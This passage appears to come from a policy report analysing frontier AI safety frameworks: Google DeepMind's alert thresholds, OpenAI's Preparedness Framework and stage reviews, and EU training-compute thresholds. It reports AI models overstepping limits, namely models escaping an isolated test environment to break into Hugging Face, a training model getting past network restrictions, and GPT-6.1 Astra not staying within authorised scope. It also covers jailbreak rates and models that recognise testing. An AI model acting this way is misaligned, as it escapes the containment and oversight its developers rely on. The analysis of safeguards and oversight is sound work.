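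The formula depends on an accurate estimate of *d*, and METR's estimate fell by a fifth when it changed its tasks. A developer that assumes a doubling time of seven months would set the alert at 11 hours. If the true doubling time is four months, a model that scores just below the alert but has a real ability of 22 hours would cross the danger line about three and a half months after the test. If the testers had missed nothing, the model would reach only 31 hours by the next test, so the reserve can absorb one mistake of this size but not two.

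Abilities may also grow in jumps. A doubling time describes a trend across many developers' models, and one company's next model may be far above it. Google DeepMind's extra tests after a jump help with this if the general benchmarks that reveal jumps also reflect the dangerous ability.

The 40-hour danger line is hard to check because METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours. Hours are also only a proxy, since a model might complete long programming projects and still fail at an attack that depends on staying hidden.

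Finally, the formula leaves no time to respond. A model just below the alert at one test could reach the danger line by the next, when the developer first learns that it has passed the alert. If new safeguards take *L* months to build, the exponent should be (*T* + *L*)/*d* + *k*. Two months of preparation would lower the alert from 7 hours to 5 at the faster pace, and from 11 to 9 at the slower one. This extra time matters more for a model that staff already use to do AI research than for misuse, where Google DeepMind can withhold the model until the safeguards are ready.

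### Moving the alert in either direction

Google DeepMind may adjust its alert thresholds, or test more often, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. In the example, if the doubling time fell from seven months to four, the alert threshold would drop from 11 hours to 7, while the danger line would stay at 40 hours.

An alert threshold can also move closer to the critical level. If a model has reached the alert threshold but the company judges that its risks are acceptable and its abilities are still far from the critical level, the response plan may include updating the threshold. The framework does not specify a direction, but raising the threshold makes sense if the alert went off too early. Otherwise every later model would trigger the alert too, and staff might begin to treat it as routine.

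Raising the alert threshold is safe only if the company has evidence that a smaller buffer is enough. Suppose a model scores 8 hours against an alert of 7. At the faster pace, and with the reserve used up, its successors could reach 40 hours in just over five months, before the next test is due, so the alert was warranted. The gap between 8 and 40 is therefore not a reason to raise the threshold, though evidence that abilities are doubling every seven months would justify raising it to 11 hours.

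Gekker and colleagues' advice to settle thresholds before seeing results applies here. Google DeepMind announced in advance that its alert thresholds could change, but not what evidence would justify a change or how large it could be. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or just suits the company.

### Gemini and the cyber alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and its successors have reached it too. Google DeepMind published its most detailed results in November 2025, for Gemini 3 Pro.

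Google DeepMind tests a model's cyber ability with 50 challenges in reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. It concentrated on the 12 hardest, which suit an experienced professional. Each tests a single difficult step, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. The model could run commands, write programs and search the web. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of its 10 to 200 attempts.

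Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two cases it found an unintended shortcut, but experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have succeeded without one, so Google DeepMind counted both. The result was above the alert threshold.

Comparing models on this test is fair only if they had similar numbers of attempts. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200.

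Google DeepMind expected its challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder ones. These simulate complete attacks, in which the model must investigate a target, break in, map the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Google DeepMind released it and continued to apply safeguards.

The score of zero on the 13 challenges is reassuring but not conclusive. If the challenges are a fair sample, a model that can complete a fifth of such attacks would still score zero about 5% of the time. Scoring only complete attacks also hides partial progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for other tests.

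The two sets of challenges also do not form one scale, and calculating the buffer requires the alert and critical levels to be in the same units. The model's scores of 11 out of 12 on separate steps and 0 out of 13 on complete attacks place it somewhere between the two levels, but nobody can calculate from these scores how many months of progress remain before the critical level.

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold too. Google DeepMind tested it further, both with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation for reasoning. The model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro but below the critical level. It did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once the testers accounted for cost, and even with more computation, it showed no sign of greater ability. The company published no cyber scores this time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model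 had begun to complete any of the harder attacks.

Argon came closer to the critical level. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company's conclusion that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical level for cyberattacks. The company reached the same conclusion about the critical level for biological information and the tracked level for stealth. The word "approaching" makes it unclear whether Argon had already reached those levels. In 2025 the company used a clearer category for uncertain cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level).

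Google DeepMind added safeguards and restricted who could use Argon first. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), the first users were trusted cyber defenders, who were to receive a version without cyber guardrails. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would follow once the company had strengthened its protections. The ability that triggered the alert also makes the model useful for repairing software, so the company staggered access instead of withholding the model from everyone.

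Mowshowitz also reports that Argon is much better than earlier models at recognising when it is being tested, and that the evidence is mixed on whether this affected the results. If it did, the reserve for missed ability would have to grow. At a four-month doubling time, raising *k* from one doubling to two would lower the alert threshold in the example from 7 hours to 3.5.

### An alert that a later model did not reach

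Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons in 2025. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro, released later that year, did not reach the alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than its predecessors on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, and showed no significant change on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. In September 2025 the company had revised its framework to give more weight to the harm a model would add in practice and less to ability in isolation. It considers the new alert better calibrated. Expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need, which supports the company's view.

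Even so, the change removed a warning without any fall in measured ability. The company kept its weapons safeguards, so it lost little protection this time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also below the weapons alert in February 2026, and by October the company could not rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level for biological information. If it was, the rise from below the alert to near the critical level took at most eight months. At that pace, tests six months apart would leave little time between an alert and a serious risk.

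The alert threshold for AI research is also hard to locate, because Google DeepMind has not published it. On a set of research-engineering tasks, where a human expert's reference solution scores 1, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On one task, the newer model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Both models were below the alert threshold, so it must be above 1.27. A model can beat the reference solutions without reaching the threshold because the tasks cover only a small part of what AI researchers do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) instead used a broader review of the company's own research. The review found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, but that the research process as a whole had not sped up significantly.

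### What other companies' models can already do

When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If another public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, releasing Google's model probably adds little risk. The company may also lower its recommended security level for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

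These clauses make acceptable risk depend on the state of the field. The same model could need strong safeguards in January and weaker ones in June because a competitor had released something similar. The critical levels for misuse do not depend on competitors' releases, because Google DeepMind measures a model's help against what an attacker could do without generative AI. The capability threshold is therefore criterion-referenced, while the release decision is partly norm-referenced.

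There is a good argument for considering other models. Someone who can download an unguarded model gains little from another of equal ability, so heavy restrictions on the second would mainly inconvenience honest users. But several companies can make this argument at once. Suppose attackers would cause 2 serious incidents a year without AI, and 10 if they had at least one of two equally capable, poorly guarded models. Withdrawing only one model would still leave 10 incidents a year, so each company could correctly claim that its own model adds none, even though the two together add 8.

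Google DeepMind recognises part of this problem. It says that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its recommended security levels will work only if every frontier developer applies them. But a company that relaxes its safeguards to match a competitor's makes it easier for the next company to do the same.

The comparison with other public models is one consideration among several, and the company does not list it for judging deployment safeguards for AI research and misalignment. This is sensible, because a model that sabotages Google's research does the same damage whether or not a competitor's model could do it too. For any of these thresholds, however, the company may treat its security for the weights as adequate if it matches what others apply to models with similar abilities or risks, even if that is below the level it recommends.

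## OpenAI's safety reviews from training to release

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds give the company time to respond before a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead sets two capability thresholds for each kind of danger. A model that reaches the lower threshold needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches the higher threshold also needs them during development. In 2026 a model reached the higher threshold for the first time, and OpenAI began to rewrite the framework.

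### High and Critical models

The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as High if it makes an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous, and as Critical if it could open a new route with no ready precedent.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
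| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

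OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If OpenAI has not yet specified which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, it must halt further development. A model's capability level therefore determines when most duties begin, but a few apply to High models before deployment. OpenAI must protect a High model against theft during development, and a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful action on its own initiative, before large-scale internal use.

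The first version, from December 2023, also had separate limits for release and development. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that OpenAI could release a model that scored "medium" or below with its safeguards on, and could continue developing one that scored "high" or below. In 2025 OpenAI said that repeating capability tests on a model with safeguards was a flawed approach. A model that refuses a test question looks incapable, even though an attacker might get around the refusal. The company now assesses capabilities and safeguards separately.

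The duties during development help only if OpenAI notices in time that a model is becoming Critical. The framework requires automated tests before deployment, but it requires them at an earlier checkpoint only if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that the unfinished model could do severe harm. If OpenAI underestimates a model, it may test too late.

The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

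### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The system card presented the High rating as a precaution. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* links the rating to a trusted-access pilot programme for cybersecurity work. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at the High level.

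In early August, Astra, a model still in development, did so well in several days of internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level. Expert assessments supported the same conclusion. OpenAI announced this on 7 August, a day after reaching its conclusion, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing.

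On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks that use known security flaws. Its training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks.

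The first definition of Critical refers to "many" systems, but the published expert assessments cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had further evidence or interpreted the definition broadly. Because the threshold triggers safeguards, interpreting it too broadly is safer than interpreting it too narrowly.

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, but limited who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September.

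The published safeguard results explain some of this caution. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten unrelated jailbreaks and each had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get past the refusals 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors accounts and uses filters, so the chance of a successful attack should be lower.

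OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a difficult assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests. Astra never did, but how reassuring that is depends on the number of tests. If a model has no failures in *n* independent tests, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is 10% for 30 tests and 1% for 300.

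### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their cyber abilities escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and data. The public had no access to these versions, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out.

A year and a half earlier, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. The breach exposed a similar gap in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. The framework requires misuse safeguards for such a model before release and misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use, but neither requirement covers a test in an isolated environment.

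Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards it was already using on released models would have prevented the breach, but it had not applied them at the stage when the breach occurred. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered riskier. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

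### Rewriting the framework

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited the breach, the early results for Astra and rapid progress in its internal research. The new framework is to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the breach.

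By then OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also required monitoring in more situations, which used roughly 20% as much computation as running the monitored models. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

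OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework. On 28 September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, and the recent entries in its publication index, *Safety Systems*, do not include a new version. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update.

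It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed its rule to halt development. It continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls, and it restarted the large run four days before it designated Astra as Critical. In its defence, the Critical rating was only a possibility for most of August, and the company put new security requirements in place before the restart. But it wrote those requirements while the large run was on hold until they were ready. Gekker and colleagues advise settling thresholds before seeing results to avoid this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether the schedule influenced the standard.

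### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

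*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment. Extending them to training is difficult because the system keeps changing. An argument written at the start of a training run has to cover versions of the model that do not exist yet, so whoever writes it needs to predict how the model will change or set points for updating the argument.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior people, such as a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation for a training run, and each could veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run would also be accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected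 run would pause automatically. OpenAI had begun implementing these recommendations but expected to revise them.

Letting any one reviewer veto a case is stricter than requiring a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw. A flawed case would get past all three 6% of the time, but would win a majority 35% of the time. A veto also causes more delay. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a sound case 10% of the time, a veto blocks 27% of sound cases, compared with 3% under a majority vote. The veto's advantage in catching flaws shrinks if all three reviewers rely on the same misleading test or face the same pressure to finish.

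Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can proceed without the Safety Advisory Group. The veto in the September guidelines means that every reviewer must be persuaded, because any one of them can stop a training run.

### A review before each stage

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The table combines this account with the September guidelines and the 2025 framework.

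| Stage | Use of the model | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Safety documentation for the run, early signs of aligned behaviour, and tests showing that the isolation holds | Senior leaders, each with a veto over training |
| Internal deployment | Practical work by OpenAI's employees | Stronger evidence that the model respects restrictions, and that other controls work when it does not | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, at least for agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones |
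| External deployment | Use by people and organisations outside OpenAI | A report on the model's abilities and, if it reaches a threshold, a report on its safeguards | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |

At each stage, OpenAI considers whether its combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. Access widens with each stage, as exposure does in drug trials. Employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour.

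As with Anthropic's safety arguments, OpenAI needs more evidence when controls are weaker, even if it tolerates the same risk. Suppose it accepts a 0.1% chance that a model tries to do serious harm and succeeds. If isolation during training fails against 1% of attempts, OpenAI can accept a 10% chance that the model tries, and about 30 tests in which the model never tries would support that. If controls fail against 10% of attempts once employees use the model, OpenAI can accept only a 1% chance that it tries. That takes about 300 such tests, and the model must behave in ordinary use as it does in the tests.

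Isolation may also be weaker than the developer assumes. On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. If isolation in the example fails to stop 5% of attempts rather than 1%, the developer needs about 150 clean tests during training instead of 30.

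The November account says that OpenAI's decisions "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves some discretion over who takes part in these reviews. It would be useful to know which decisions must go to the group, particularly for internal deployment, where outsiders are unlikely to hear of a decision that does not.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest public test of such a review is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November account, OpenAI said it held GPT-6.1 Astra back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

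The decision is evidence that a review can stop a release OpenAI had already planned, despite the commercial cost. The reported reason was the model's behaviour rather than a new dangerous ability. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released the original Astra at the Critical level and described it as its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. Its successor apparently did not do so reliably. A developer therefore cannot assume that a good alignment result for one version will hold for the next.

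A single refusal is limited evidence about the process, because it does not show how often OpenAI approves models it should stop, or how bad a result has to be before it delays a release. OpenAI also made this decision two months after the Hugging Face breach, when a second failure would have been especially embarrassing. A similar decision in a quieter year would be stronger evidence that the reviews work.

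### Who checks the reviewers

Critics object that OpenAI sets the standards, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has passed. This concern predates Astra. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that management makes the final decisions, and cited reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then head of preparedness, replied that automated testing had helped the company find a good balance.

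OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's, but OpenAI judges for itself whether the change raises the risk. Requiring OpenAI only to be more protective than the other developer also lets a careless competitor lower the standard.

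California sued OpenAI in November, after the breach. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleged the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He also accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

OpenAI has responded mainly by bringing in outside assessors. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study parts of its training, alignment tests and monitoring. OpenAI says they will have some of the same resources as its own researchers, including unfinished models, training data and conversations with staff. Under the agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from the published reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

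In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators have short contracts, cannot read the company's internal messages and can talk to only some of its staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

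Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the most important omission for a system of stage reviews, because an assessor might find that a test is good without learning whether anyone acted on a bad result. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, would partly address this, because OpenAI intends to explain how test results inform its release decisions.

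In September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national regulation based on capability, arguing that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", as The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported. Existing legal duties during development are separate from OpenAI's own reviews.

In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed an industry-wide series of capability thresholds. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Common standards would also reduce the disadvantage a careful company faces when it waits, which is the problem that led Anthropic to make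 its own delays depend on competitors.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which they consider the closest thing they have to an IQ for models. Developers can track it throughout training, so it could mark capability stages on a common scale. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it doesn't change when someone gives the finished model better tools. OpenAI's other proposed evaluations would have to detect that kind of progress.

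## Legal thresholds based on training compute

Altman and Brockman propose thresholds based on what a model can do. Two laws already in force, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, instead cover models mainly according to how much computation was used to train them. A developer can count this computation before the model is ready to test. But the count is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve.

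### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", usually the companies that develop the models and put them on the market. Providers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

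A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's abilities do not create a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. It must then consider the criteria in the Act's annex, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*:

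- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or a stand-in such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text and images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how independently the model acts and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
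- the number of registered end users

The definition of high-impact capabilities is norm-referenced, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, but the 10^25 threshold is fixed. The Act therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this without a new law. However, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

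### Whether an example model crosses the line

Suppose a developer rents 5,000 chips for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and the developer achieves 40% of that in practice. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. The total is

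5,000 × 10^15 × 5.18 × 10^6 × 0.4 = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model just crosses the training compute threshold, but it would fall below it if the chips ran at 38% of peak performance. At €2.50 per chip per hour, the training run costs €18 million, which fits the estimate of tens of millions of euros in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

The developer can also estimate the total from the design of the model. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. The training compute is therefore roughly

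*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters active at each step and *D* is the number of tokens. If the model in the example has 100 billion active parameters and learns from 16 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line. However, the law counts all the computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. Another 5 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25.

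The two methods' estimates for the original run differ by only 8%, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Erben and colleagues report that the methods usually agree and never differ by more than a factor of two, and they recommend that providers report both estimates. Most large models are not so close to the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 by a more detailed calculation.

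### Why a fixed figure ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Leading developers also keep increasing the computation they use, so the same threshold catches a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Erben and colleagues estimate that this computation grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

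The table shows how much a threshold of 10^25, set in late 2023, would have to change for each purpose. The values are based on the assumption that each year algorithms become three times as efficient, as in Anthropic's example, and frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold.

| Years since 2023 | Figure that catches the same abilities | Figure that catches the same part of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
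| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

After three years, the two figures differ by a factor of about 2,500. Lawmakers have to choose between them, as psychologists do between keeping old norms and updating them. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which points towards the rising figure. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping novices make a biological weapon, would need the falling one.

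The count also leaves out gains from longer reasoning and better tools after training. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, yet the model became the basis of DeepSeek-R1, one of the leading reasoning models of early 2025.

A small model can also learn from a large one. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, using two operations per parameter for each token, and a model with 10 billion parameters trains on them. Writing the text takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 6 × 10^22, so the total is under 3% of the threshold. The small model may learn some of the abilities that concern regulators, though not everything the large one knows. If the large model belongs to another company, the computation is difficult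 to count because the small model's developer cannot see how much that company used.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing old base models and improving them with post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but the growing role of post-training makes the problem more serious. Large-scale reinforcement learning still adds to the compute total, however, so the link between training compute and ability has weakened but not disappeared.

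### Proposals to change the figure

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The EU amended other parts of the Act in July, but the consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

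Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Their study is independent advice, not the Commission's position. They argue that the threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 would include many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 by dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the regulator's workload is very hard to predict. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties for models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

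A higher threshold helps a regulator that can examine only a few models. Suppose 200 models exceed 10^25, including all 15 that need close scrutiny, and 25 exceed 10^26, including 13 of those 15. A regulator that can examine 30 models a year, and chooses at random among the 200, will reach about two of the 15. With the higher threshold, it can examine all 25 models and reach 13. It could reach even more by keeping the lower threshold and choosing models by their benchmark scores, but the providers of the models it didn't choose would still have to meet all the duties.

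Moving the threshold to 10^26 would solve the problem only briefly. If frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it rises tenfold in about 18 months. Erben and colleagues therefore also suggest linking the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. But developers rarely publish their training compute, and one enormous run could raise the threshold enough to exempt every smaller competitor. A threshold linked to the general trend in training compute would be more stable.

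The Centre for Future Generations would instead add a third tier of rules, with a higher compute threshold and stricter requirements for the next generation of models. Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would remain subject to the current rules, although both thresholds would still become outdated over time.

### The case for a simple legal line

A developer can work out before a training run whether the law will apply. The Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers would typically know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins. Measuring computation takes little extra effort, because it is so expensive that companies already track it carefully. A developer that stays under the threshold by training with less computation tends to get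 a weaker model.

Evaluations offer less certainty than measurements of training compute, as Anthropic's difficulty in clearing Opus 4.6 showed. A law that applied only to models with a proven dangerous ability could let a developer avoid it by testing badly.

However, early notice does not indicate what the model will be able to do. Two developers could each use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, one to train a model that writes fiction and the other to train a model that finds flaws in software, and the law would presume the same systemic risk for both. The threshold is therefore better suited to deciding which developers must test their models than which safeguards a model needs. If the law covers a model unnecessarily, it creates extra work, while the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold may have no duty to test it unless the Commission designates the model.

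### How the Code of Practice divides a model's life

The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets requirements beyond the compute threshold, and these depend on both lifecycle stage and capability stage.

| Time | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Throughout development and use | Run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it has defined and justified |
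| Before placing the model on the market | Complete a full risk assessment and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models |
| Before releasing a change that undermines the case for accepting the model's risk | Repeat the full assessment and update the model report |
| Every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Send an updated model report, unless an exception applies |
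| At least every 12 months after the model goes on the market | Check whether its safety framework is still adequate |

Trigger points can depend on time, training compute, how much computation a model uses when it answers, and which tools it has. The last two would catch improvements that the Act's compute threshold misses. Providers choose the points themselves and could space them too far apart, but the AI Office can ask them to justify their choice.

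To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider defines risk tiers by a model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The provider also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. In 2025, Anthropic dropped a similar promise to plan one level ahead.

When a provider compares a model with the tiers, it must leave a safety margin for missed abilities, later improvements, and users who get around the safeguards. The Code does not specify the size of this margin, so two providers could calculate very different margins from the same evidence.

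A provider must update its model report if it has reason to think the argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. More post-training, a new tool or longer reasoning could each have this effect. So could a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, a major change in how people use the model, or a better test that exposes weaknesses in earlier tests. The provider may skip a six-monthly report if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

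### When a modified model creates new duties

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model that its original provider trains further is still the same model. If another company modifies the model, that company becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

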